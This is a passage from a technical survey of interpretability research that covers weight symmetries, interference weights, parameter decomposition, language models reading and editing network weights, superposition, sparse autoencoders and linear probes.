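The weights also depend on arbitrary choices. Swapping the two neurons changes the list of weights but not the function. Multiplying the weights into h₁ by 10 and dividing its output weight by 10 also leaves the function unchanged, because ReLU(10z) is 10 × ReLU(z).

| Version | Weights into h₁ | Weights into h₂ | Output weights | y at (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
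| Original | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2 |
| Neurons swapped | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 1, 1 | 2 |
| h₁ rescaled | 10, −10 | −1, 1 | 0.1, 1 | 2 |

Researchers call such changes *symmetries*. A layer of 1,024 neurons can be ordered in more than 10²⁶³⁹ ways without changing what the network computes. With ReLU neurons, each ordering also has infinitely many equivalent rescaled versions. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats symmetries as a basic part of understanding weights. Some methods that learn from weights account for the reordering of neurons, according to *WeightBench* (2026), a test of how well language models work with the weights of other networks.

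Because of these symmetries, comparing two trained networks weight by weight reveals very little, even if they compute the same function. The size of a weight is also a poor guide to its importance. In the last row of the table, the weights into h₁ are ten times as large as those into h₂, but each neuron contributes as much to the output as it did before.

Symmetry is a smaller obstacle than dependence on the input, because researchers can study quantities that stay the same under these changes. The product of a weight into h₁ and the weight out of it is the same before and after rescaling. In an attention head, the query and key matrices together determine how much one token draws on another. Doubling one matrix and halving the other doesn't change the result, so researchers often multiply them together and study the product.

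### Virtual weights and interference

Products of weights can also connect parts of a network that no single weight joins. In a transformer, every component reads from the residual stream and adds to it, so each component can directly affect any later one. Researchers calculate the strength of this direct effect, called a *virtual weight*, by multiplying the earlier component's output weights by the later one's input weights. If the output weights are (1, 0) and the input weights are (0.5, 2), the virtual weight is 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 2 = 0.5.

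Networks seem to store more features in the residual stream than it has dimensions, so the features have to share dimensions. This keeps virtual weights from being a good basis for a wiring diagram. Suppose a network has to pass on which of three tokens, A, B or C, it has received, through a stream with only two dimensions. It can give each token a direction 120 degrees from the others and let each output read along its own token's direction. The virtual weight from A to output A is then 1, but the virtual weights from A to outputs B and C are both −½. The task doesn't require these negative weights, which arise because three directions in a plane can't all be at right angles to each other.

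If A arrives alone, the outputs are 1, −½ and −½, and a ReLU turns them into 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If A and B arrive together, the outputs after the ReLU are ½, ½ and 0, so both signals lose half their strength. The compression does little harm as long as A and B rarely occur together.

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied larger versions of this arrangement and called the unwanted connections that compression creates *interference weights*. In one experiment, they trained two networks with different random starting points to store 100 features in 20 dimensions. The useful virtual weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a more realistic toy network, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, the interference weights overlapped in size with the useful ones.

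Two definitions of interference have been proposed. One compares each virtual weight with the weight that an uncompressed network would have. The other depends on whether removing the weight makes the network's loss worse. A real language model has no uncompressed original, so the second definition is easier to use.

### Interference weights in a trained language model

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, applied the loss definition to a transformer trained on real text and code. The model had about 2.9 million parameters, with a single layer of four attention heads and 1,024 ReLU neurons, a 256-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They kept it small so that they could run the most accurate tests.

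Virtual weights are valid only between nonlinear steps, where multiplying matrices gives the exact result. Because the neurons are nonlinear, Turner and colleagues replaced the MLP layer with a *transcoder*, a second network trained to imitate the layer using 4,096 features that are easier to interpret than the neurons. They then calculated every virtual weight among the tokens, positions, features and outputs, which turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights.

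For example, in the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN". The largest virtual weight directly from "IN" to an output favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. There is no reason for this connection, though someone reading the weights might look for one. Other paths through the network outweigh it, so it has almost no effect on what the model predicts.

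To find such weights systematically, Turner and colleagues measured *effectiveness* and *helpfulness*. A weight's effectiveness is an estimate of how much removing it would change the model's predictions, averaged over about 537 million tokens. Its helpfulness is how much the loss rises when they remove it, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. The connection to "utions" was harmful and about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". When they ranked the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size, "E" came second, after "T", which follows "IN" more often.

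Large weights were sometimes informative. A feature for Chinese text had its largest virtual weights to a Chinese full stop and to the first bytes of Chinese characters. But another feature, active on newlines in computer code, had its largest positive weights from positions in the text, so it appeared to track position. A second path through the attention layer almost exactly cancelled these contributions. As with x₁ in the two-neuron network, looking at only one path would give a wrong answer.

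Turner and colleagues then removed virtual weights, starting with the least effective. Removing 70% of them raised the loss by about 0.01, which corresponds to giving the correct token about 1% less probability on a typical prediction. Removing 85% raised the loss by less than 0.1, which corresponds to a drop in probability of less than 10%. Removing most of the virtual weights therefore simplifies the diagram with little loss of accuracy.

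Fifteen per cent of the 331 million virtual weights is still about 50 million connections, 17 times as many as the model had parameters, which is far from simple. Cutting the number of virtual weights to 1%, roughly the original parameter count, badly hurt performance. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, and the most helpful 2.43% accounted for an estimated 90% of the total helpfulness. Keeping only that 2.43% of all the virtual weights would still leave about 8 million connections to explain, and removing many weights together could have effects that testing them one at a time would not reveal.

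The experiment shows that interference is real and that researchers can identify it, but removing it didn't make the network readable. Turner and colleagues suspect their choice of features is the reason, since the same computation can need many connections with one set of features and few with another. This is plausible, particularly because some of their transcoder's features still mixed several meanings, but they haven't yet found a better set.

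### Splitting the weights into parts

Turner and colleagues kept the network's matrices and asked which connections between features matter. *Parameter decomposition* instead tries to find a better way to divide up the weights themselves, as a sum of components of which only a few are necessary on any given input.

Take the weights into the neurons of the two-neuron network. They form a matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which is the sum of two simpler matrices:

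[1 −1; −1 1] = [1 −1; 0 0] + [0 0; −1 1]

Deleting the last matrix leaves y unchanged at (3, 1), because h₂ is off there, and deleting the one before it leaves y unchanged at (1, 3). Each matrix is necessary for about half of all inputs, and each is easy to describe, for example as "how far x₁ exceeds x₂".

Braun and colleagues introduced the approach in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) and tested it on three toy networks. The components had to add up to the original weights and be as simple as possible, with as few as possible active on each input. According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), the original method picked a fixed number of active components using estimates of their influence. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) kept the same conditions but reduced the computation needed for the search. It used rank-one pieces, each of which reads the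 activations along one direction and writes along another, and it trained a helper network to predict which pieces are needed for each input.

Bushnaq and colleagues, half of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, extended this to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Their method writes each weight matrix W as

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

where each term is one piece, v is the direction it reads and u the direction it writes. The helper network gives every piece an importance between 0 and 1 for each token. A piece with importance 1 has to stay as it is. If the importance is 0, the researchers should be able to remove the piece, or any fraction of it, in combination with any other unimportant pieces, without changing the model's output much. Testing every combination would take far too long, so the training procedure tries random combinations and also searches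 for the ones that do most damage.

Removing pieces of a network separately as well as together rules out some false explanations. Two pieces might push the output in opposite directions and cancel out. Removing both would then change nothing, which could suggest that neither is in use, but removing just one would change the output and show that both are.

The procedure also penalises pieces that are important too often. Without this penalty, a decomposition could keep the first matrix of the two-neuron network whole, as a piece that every input needs, because the matrix is already rank-one (one row is minus the other). Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this problem in some of their decompositions, where a single piece seemed to do two unrelated jobs depending on whether its input was positive or negative.

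The finished decomposition used 9,972 of the 38,912 pieces it was allowed. On average, 205 were important for any one token. Many of the pieces were easy to label. For example, one piece in an attention layer was active on the word "it", and another on punctuation and spaces. Increasing the number of pieces available hardly changed the number used, which suggests that the method was finding structure in the model rather than using however many pieces it was given.

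Some pieces also spanned multiple attention heads. Several heads in one layer attended to recent tokens, mainly because of a single pair of pieces spread across them. Removing one piece of this pair greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing most other pieces of the same kind had little effect. Someone studying the heads one at a time would have seen only parts of this mechanism.

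Goodfire's *Paper Summary* describes an edit based on the decomposition. The researchers found a piece that recognises the eyes of emoticons such as ":)" and changed it by hand so that it wrote the direction for the letter "o". The edited model then predicted a shocked face for every emoticon. This is good evidence that the piece's label is correct, because the researchers predicted the result and nobody had trained the model to produce it.

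The decomposition as a whole is less accurate than these examples might suggest. The original model's loss was 2.71. The loss was 2.72 with all the pieces in place, but between 2.94 and 3.02 with only the pieces marked as important, a level the original had reached after about a tenth of its training. So the pieces marked as unimportant do contribute something together. A short search for damaging combinations changed the model's predictions moderately, and a search eight times as long destroyed them. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such searches isn't necessarily desirable, but they don't claim to know exactly how resistant a faithful decomposition should be.

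Olah and colleagues raised a more basic doubt about whether the weights for different mechanisms add together at all. Suppose two features share one dimension, one stored as positive values and the other as negative values. If the network has to double both, a single weight of 2 is enough. That 2 is not in any sense the sum of one feature's weight and the other's. One could call it a single shared component, but Olah and colleagues expect other cases where features share weights only partly and this answer seems less natural.

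A comment in the online discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* acknowledges that the method would also struggle to separate several circuits in one layer if every token used all of them. The paper's announcement nevertheless calls the approach "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about. This is still a prediction, because Qwen3.8-Max has about 36,000 times as many parameters as the model decomposed in the paper.

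### Training networks with fewer connections

Researchers could also avoid the problem by training networks whose weights are easier to read. In 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained *weight-sparse* transformers, keeping most of the weights at zero during training. A neuron with a few connections is easier to trace than one with thousands, and there are fewer accidental connections to explain.

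Researchers trained models on Python code and gave them simple tasks with two possible continuations. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its performance, which left a small circuit. The remaining neurons often corresponded to natural concepts, with a few straightforward connections between them.

For a model of a given size, making the weights sparser made the circuits easier to understand but the model worse at predicting text. Larger models could predict better at the same level of interpretability, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In this trade-off, unlike the one Gilpin and colleagues describe, the network itself becomes less capable.

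Turner and colleagues cite a replication by Drori, which found that circuits from weight-sparse models can be small and interpretable but still unfaithful to how the model computes its answers. Weight-sparse training makes circuits smaller, but someone still has to check them against the network's behaviour. It also doesn't explain the dense networks that people use, though Gao and colleagues had preliminary results on adapting the method to them.

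### Language models that read weights

Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (November 2026) that language models can read and write weights directly. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a list of the 17,253 weights of a small game-playing network and asked which game it played. Astra had no tools and couldn't run the network. It correctly answered Breakout, and also identified networks for Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway.

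Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, repeated the test three times per network, and Astra was right in all 12 runs. When they shuffled the weights within each matrix, its accuracy fell to chance, so it was using the weights rather than guessing. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, got three correct answers from a much smaller model, but Goworek and colleagues found that the same model was right in only 50 of 132 runs.

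The design of the game networks helps explain these results. Each network receives a 10 × 10 board with five channels, labelled with roles such as "agent" and "moving objects". That makes 500 inputs with 32 weights each, so 16,000 of the 17,253 weights belong to a known square and a known kind of object. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, used three lines of code to turn these weights into a picture that shows the Breakout paddle as a line along the bottom. Training produces this picture because squares where an object never appears don't affect the loss, so their weights stay near their small starting values. The weights of Shen's handwritten digit classifier, which formed a ring for "0", are readable for the same reason.

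Goworek and colleagues trained networks on new games to test whether Astra could work out more than the picture. One was Whac-A-Mole, in which the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing to stay still. Astra found the nine holes and named the game in every run, but it described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them. In another game, an asteroid falls towards a spaceship that shoots at it. Astra described the layout almost perfectly but never identified the ship as the source of the bullets. It inferred a rule of this kind only once, in a shooting game, with 64% confidence. The positions of objects can be read from the first layer, but the rules depend on how later neurons respond to combinations of inputs.

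Takehi and colleagues asked Astra for a network that plays Breakout, and it wrote 20,486 weights in one reply, of which only 815 were nonzero. The network scored 517 points. It predicts the column where the ball will land and moves the paddle there. Goworek and colleagues gave the weights to two language models, which each translated them into Python without running the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested.

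A neural network can be understandable even though it consists of weights. Astra planned its network first and assigned each neuron a job, much as a programmer would, and another model could recover the plan. In the networks that Takehi and colleagues trained on the games, nearly all the weights were nonzero, and no plan existed beforehand. Planning works less well for tasks that people can't reduce to rules. When Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for a network to classify handwritten digits, its attempts averaged about 50% accuracy, compared with 97% for a trained network of the same shape.

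### Editing a language model's weights

In their best-known result, Takehi and colleagues asked Astra to make a larger network better at mathematics without training it. The network was Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model with about 800 million parameters. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and the model's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

*The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* (Honnibal, 2026) points out that Astra could write Python programs and run the model on up to 50 batches of text, so it did not rely on reading a list of weights. In the experiments where Astra saw only raw weights, the networks had between 17,000 and 172,000 weights.

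Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, explained how the edit works. The original model often got stuck repeating the same lines, and 93% of its answers on MATH-500 reached the length limit. Astra wrote four pairs of texts, with productive reasoning in one and a repetitive version in the other, and recorded the residual stream on both. The difference between the averages gave a direction u, in which the stream moves when the model is looping. Astra then changed some of the weights that write to the stream in two layers. Each such column of weights, w, became

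w − α(u · w)u.

With α = 1, the column writes nothing along u. Astra chose α = 6, which reverses the column's original component along u and makes it five times as strong, so the column pushes the model away from looping. After the edit, only 33% of answers reached the limit.

Barry noticed that most of Astra's ten hours had gone into choosing which columns to change and by how much. That choice is a *linear program*, a standard problem of minimising a sum subject to linear constraints. Barry required the edit to push hard against u on looping tokens and barely on productive ones, while changing the weights as little as possible. A solver took about a minute per run.

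| Version of Qwen3.5-0.8B | Weights changed | Score on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 7.0% |
| Astra's edit | 130,188 | 50.9% |
| Linear program with Astra's direction | 16,291 | 51.7% |
| Linear program with a direction found automatically | 16,271 | 47.8% |

Barry also reports that adding a steering vector to the residual stream while the model runs has the same effect without changing any weights. The linear program used Astra's choice of layers, so it didn't replace the whole investigation. Still, Yao (2026), in *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?*, also found that standard linear algebra could match or beat language models on a range of weight edits.

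These replies about Astra's skill also bear on how much the weights show. Astra and Barry both found the looping direction by running the model and comparing activations. They could use the weights to work out how to change the model's behaviour only after they had learned from the activations what to look for. Nobody had to understand how the model does mathematics to make the edit. Maier (2026) notes in *Weight-Space Programming* that the same approach barely improved a model that rarely looped, raising its score from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.

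In another experiment that Maier reviewed, Astra identified a mechanism from the weights alone. It studied three small language models that read text one character at a time, each with about 7 million weights. It multiplied their weight matrices, using a method that Elhage and colleagues had published, and identified exactly the attention heads that copy earlier text. This worked because researchers already knew what pattern to look for in the product of a copying head's weight matrices. They know of no such pattern for most of what a large model does.

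An exhaustive search is also impractical because the number of possible virtual weights grows with the square of the number of features. Olah and colleagues were already working with tens of millions of features for some models and worried that they would eventually need billions. Ten million features have 100 trillion ordered pairs, about 300,000 times as many connections as in Turner and colleagues' one-layer model, where measuring how helpful every weight was already took too much computation. A better set of features might need far fewer connections, but finding such a set depends on knowing what the activations represent.

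## Why do the activations not show what a network represents?

Researchers can record a neuron's output on millions of inputs and look at the inputs that give the highest values. If these are all pictures of dog snouts, "dog snout" is a reasonable label for the neuron. Often, though, the inputs seem unrelated, and researchers call the neuron *polysemantic*. Elhage, Hume and colleagues wrote in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that neurons with one clear meaning seem to be rare in large language models. Researchers have since disputed this, but the belief led many in the field to look for meaning in combinations of neurons instead.

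### Features as directions

A layer with d neurons outputs d numbers, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with d axes, one per neuron. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". According to the *linear representation hypothesis*, each feature has its own direction in this space, and the activation h is roughly a sum of these directions:

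h ≈ α₁f₁ + α₂f₂ + …

Here f₁ is the direction of one feature and α₁ is the strength of that feature on the current input. If the directions have length 1 and are all at right angles to each other, you can recover α₁ by taking the dot product f₁ · h, which means multiplying f₁ and h entry by entry and adding up the products.

The best-known evidence that networks represent concepts as directions comes from word embeddings, which are vectors that represent single words. Taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen", as if one direction stood for gender. Elhage and colleagues give a reason to expect such directions. A neuron starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick up a feature in a single step if the feature lies along a direction. Barez and colleagues find good support for the idea that some concepts are represented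 this way, but substantial evidence that not all of them are.

The hypothesis doesn't specify which directions matter. In an MLP layer, the ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which is some reason to expect features to line up with neurons. The residual stream has no such step. As with AlexNet's units in network dissection, we could rotate the stream and undo the rotation in the weights without changing the outputs, so we have no reason to expect a single number in the stream to mean anything by itself.

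Researchers also have no agreed definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered counting any function of the input as a feature, but that would include a mixture of "cat" and "car". Counting only properties that people understand would exclude discoveries such as a chemical structure that a network found before chemists did. Elhage and colleagues preferred to define a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to, and admitted that this definition is slightly circular.

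### How a layer could store more features than it has neurons

A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with d. According to the *superposition hypothesis*, networks use these directions to store more features than they have dimensions, though the features then interfere with one another somewhat. Neurons would then be polysemantic because there are more features than neurons.

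Elhage and colleagues showed that this can happen in a very small network. Its input x is a list of n made-up features. Each is zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze x into a shorter list h of m numbers and then reconstruct it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction that stores one feature, and the same matrix, transposed, reads the features back. Training minimises

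L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stored depended on how sparse they were. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions, however sparse the features were.

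For that linear version, the loss is roughly

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²,

where Wᵢ is the direction for feature i. The sum on the left is the cost of leaving features out, and the sum on the right is the cost of letting directions overlap. Adding the ReLU changes the balance. When only one feature is active, a negative overlap gives the other features negative readings, and the ReLU turns these into zeros at no cost.

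The three tokens that shared a plane in the previous section show how much a network can gain. Let A be the direction (1, 0), B be (−½, √3/2) and C be (−½, −√3/2), which are 120 degrees apart, and let every active feature have the value 1.

| Active features | Activation h | Readings for A, B, C | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (½, √3/2) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
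| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| None | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The output is wrong only when two or more features are active at once. If each feature is independently active 1% of the time, this happens on about 0.03% of inputs. The average squared error is then about 0.00015, compared with about 0.01 for a network that gives A and B a dimension each and drops C. Dropping C gives a lower error than these weights only when each feature is active more than a third of the time.

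The table also shows that the first number in h has no single meaning, since it is positive for A and negative for both B and C. h is the same when all three features are active as when none is, so no method could tell those two cases apart from h alone. A method could only assume that "none" is more likely because active features are rare. So to read features in superposition, a researcher has to know their directions and assume that few of them are active at once.

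Even in the toy model, a network may store some features in superposition and leave others out. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) calls this partial representation, as opposed to full representation, where every feature has a direction.

Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear which of their results would carry over to real networks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) points out that measuring superposition exactly requires knowing the true features, which nobody knows for a real model, so it is difficult to check directly whether the results carry over. Barez and colleagues still describe superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and cite work in which neurons became polysemantic even though there were enough neurons for every feature.

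### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions and few are active at a time, it may be possible to find them automatically. The most popular tool for this is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second network that rewrites activations as sums of a few directions from a long list. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. They ran the model on 500 million tokens of web text and recorded the residual stream at one layer, which gave a vector x of 2,304 numbers for each token. An encoder turns x into a much longer list,

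z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc),

in which each entry is called a *latent*. Their SAEs had 73,728 latents. A decoder then tries to rebuild the activation:

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Each column of W_dec is the direction that belongs to one latent. In the standard version, training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the latents. The squared error pushes the SAE to rebuild x accurately, while the penalty pushes most latents to zero. Penalising the *number* of active latents would be more direct, but a small change in the weights usually leaves that number unchanged, so gradient descent would have nothing to follow. The columns of W_dec also have to keep a length of 1. Otherwise training could lower the penalty by making every latent smaller and every column longer, without switching any latents off.

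The penalty makes the latents slightly too small. If an activation consists of one direction with a strength of 1, the SAE minimises (1 − z)² + λz, where z is the latent, which gives z = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the latent is 0.9 instead of 1. Many newer SAEs avoid this *shrinkage* by keeping the k largest latents and setting the rest to zero.

The latents still need labels. Usually, a language model reads passages on which a latent is active and writes a short description of the latent. A language model then uses the description to predict whether the latent will be active on other passages, and the accuracy of these predictions is the latent's interpretability score. Early SAEs produced latents for DNA sequences and legal terms, and researchers later applied SAEs to models as large as GPT-4.

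However, the training objective does not measure how the network uses its activations. In the table above, A and B together give a vector of length 1 that points halfway between them. If the pair occurs often enough, an SAE with a spare latent can give the pair its own direction, which reduces the penalty from 2λ to λ. A researcher would then find a latent for "A and B", though the network stores only A and B. A related distortion is *absorption*, where a latent for a general concept fails to activate on some examples because a more specific latent activates instead.

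### Do the latents belong to the network?

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested SAEs much as Adebayo and colleagues had tested saliency maps. They replaced the weights of Pythia language models, which had between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers of the same average size and spread. The resulting networks were useless at predicting text, yet SAEs trained on their activations often had interpretability scores close to those of SAEs trained on the real models, especially for the larger models. The scores fell to about chance only when Heap and colleagues fed in fresh noise every time a token appeared.

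A random network still passes on information about which token it received, and a latent that responds to a single word is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread across tokens. Latents from the random networks mostly responded to one token or a few, while those from trained networks responded to a wider variety in later layers. So the SAEs found something in the trained models that was missing from the random ones, but the usual score did not reflect it. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs fail on trained models.

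Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial activations built from known directions. They used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time and some active far more often than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

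Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on real activations while keeping each latent's direction close to a random starting point, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. These SAEs scored 0.88 for interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs of the same type, and did as well or better when used to edit facts in the model. I think this comparison makes ordinary SAEs look worse than they are. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to a random vector can still have a component of 0.6 along something it has learned, which is far more than the cosine of about 0.02 typical of two random directions in 2,304 dimensions. When the researchers froze the directions completely, the variance explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58 for one type of SAE, and the editing score fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6 for another. But even the frozen SAEs matched ordinary ones at classifying text with a single latent,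 perhaps because some of the 73,728 latents will fit almost any concept by chance. The researchers present their results as a criticism of how SAEs are evaluated rather than of SAEs themselves.

The evaluations of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have problems. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited the measures in SAEBench, the standard test suite. On two of them, an SAE's score could get worse as training went on, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. Only seven of 34 measures could reliably distinguish four close variants of one design, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.

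### Do SAEs help with practical tasks?

Researchers can ask whether SAEs are useful without settling what the true features are. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs help detect harmful requests to a chatbot, including ones disguised by tricks that were not in the training examples. They hoped that a detector built from a few meaningful latents would work better on new tricks than an ordinary *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations.

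Instead, linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new tricks. A detector that used only one SAE latent couldn't fit the training examples, and one that used about 20 fit them but did noticeably worse on new tricks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap. The team made SAE research a lower priority, but said that SAEs were not useless and that others should continue to work on them.

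Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, replied that the experiment did not test whether SAEs decompose activations well. Even a perfect decomposition might not give detectors that generalise better, because that depends on whether a few concepts are enough for the task. A member of the DeepMind team accepted that the change of view rested on several failures rather than this one, but still thought that such a large gap meant the SAEs had missed the right concepts. Either harmful intent isn't a basic concept for the model or the SAEs failed to find it. The experiment can't show which, but in both cases a list of latents would be a poor guide to whether a request is harmful.

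*Position* (2025), a defence of SAEs, argues that the negative results come from tasks where researchers already know which concept they want. SAEs may be more valuable for finding concepts that nobody thought to look for. Smith and colleagues had one such success when latents revealed accidental formatting differences between their harmful and harmless examples, such as prompts that ended in brackets. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that simpler methods could also detect such problems, though it did not rule out other uses for SAEs.

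More recent work has not settled the matter. Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which tools for reading activations did not help AI agents predict another model's behaviour more than reading its transcripts did. The defence based on discovery seems reasonable to me, but it gives SAEs a smaller role than their early supporters hoped for. A latent is then only a hypothesis about what the network might represent, which researchers have to test by other means.

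### The part that SAEs leave out

An SAE in Korznikov and colleagues' study explained 85% of the variance, but the other 15% may contain something important. When Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on an SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, the probes did significantly worse on new tricks, so the SAE had lost information about harmful intent.

A bigger dictionary might fix this if the remainder consists of features that the SAE had no room for. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) tested this by separating the part of the remainder that a linear function of the activation can predict from the rest. The linear part shrank as SAEs grew, as expected if larger SAEs were picking up missing features. The nonlinear part stayed roughly constant, although it shrank when more latents could be active at once.

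Narrower training data has a similar effect to a bigger dictionary. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained SAEs only on clinical text and found that they left less reconstruction error than general ones, but that a larger share of that error was nonlinear. Some of the nonlinear error may come from flaws in the encoder, which has to estimate every latent in one step, and some may come from features that are not single directions.

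### Features that form curves and surfaces

The values of some concepts form a natural shape. Days of the week form a cycle, and temperatures form a line from cold to hot. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) recorded activations from Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on sentences that differed mainly in one such value. The activations for days formed a loop, with neighbouring days next to each other. Those for colours lay on a curved surface, arranged by hue and lightness. When the researchers gradually moved activations from the average for one value towards the average for another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's predictions changed smoothly. So the model's outputs depend on these shapes.

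In their account, an activation is still a sum, but each concept contributes a point on its own curve or surface (a *manifold*) instead of a multiple of one direction:

x = f₁(m₁) + f₂(m₂) + …,

where m₁ is the position on the manifold of one concept, and f₁ places it in the activation space. The linear representation hypothesis is the special case where every manifold is a straight ray.

An SAE can represent a loop in more than one way. Suppose the seven days lie on a circle in a plane. Three latents whose directions are 120 degrees apart can rebuild every point on it, because each point is a weighted sum of one or two of them. None of the three would have a sensible label, since each would be active on several days. Or the SAE can give each day its own latent. Those latents are easy to label, but a reader would see seven separate features and miss that they form a circle. Bhalla and colleagues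 found that real SAEs mix the two, with redundant latents that cover different, overlapping stretches of a curve.

They argue that this explains several complaints about SAEs. Two training runs may find different latents because the same curve can be divided in many equally good ways. Pushing an activation along one latent's direction moves it off the curve, so the model may behave oddly. Labels can be confusing because a latent makes sense only alongside its neighbours. On this account, SAEs store the right information, but researchers shouldn't treat each latent as a feature. Curves don't explain every failure, though, because Korznikov and colleagues built their artificial activations from straight directions only, and most of their SAEs still missed over 90% of those directions.

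Bhalla and colleagues suggest finding groups of latents that tend to be active together or to exclude one another, and treating each group as one object. They recovered known shapes this way without labelled examples. However, they consider the approach unreliable because many latents take part in several shapes, and they recommend it only until better tools exist.

### What a probe can and cannot establish

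Researchers who already know which property they care about don't need an SAE. They can collect activations from inputs with and without the property and train a linear probe, which answers "yes" whenever

w · h + b > 0.

Here h is the activation, and training chooses w and b to separate the two sets. If the probe is accurate on new examples, the activations contain information about the property in a form that a weighted sum can extract. Researchers prefer simple probes because a powerful one might compute the property from other information in h.

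A probe can fail even when the information is present in the activations. If the days of the week lie in order on a circle, no straight line can separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the rest, so a linear probe for those three days fails even though the position on the circle determines the day exactly.

A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and every later weight that multiplies the second one is zero. A probe could predict a property perfectly from the second number, but changing that number would have no effect on the output. Something like this seems to happen in real models. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) looked at cases where a model had picked the wrong answer. A probe on the model's last layer found the right answer 73.9% of the time, about 37 times the rate expected by chance.

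The information can even be present in the scores from which the model picks its answer. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a simple example. The correct answer is 0 or 1, equally often. The network always gives answer 0 a score of 0. It gives answer 1 a score of −2 when the correct answer is 0 and −1 when the correct answer is 1. Answer 0 always has the higher score, so the network always picks it and is wrong half the time, but anyone who looks at the score for answer 1 can tell which answer is correct.

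To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers have to change the activations and see what happens to the output. The results of these interventions often disagree with those of probes. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activations for the parts of the image that contained objects changed the answer, although probes could recover little about the count from them. In the last layer, probes could read the count from those activations, but replacing them no longer changed the answer. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) describes a model in which probes worked across a wide range of early layers, which narrowed the search but could not identify the one layer where intervening had the largest effect.

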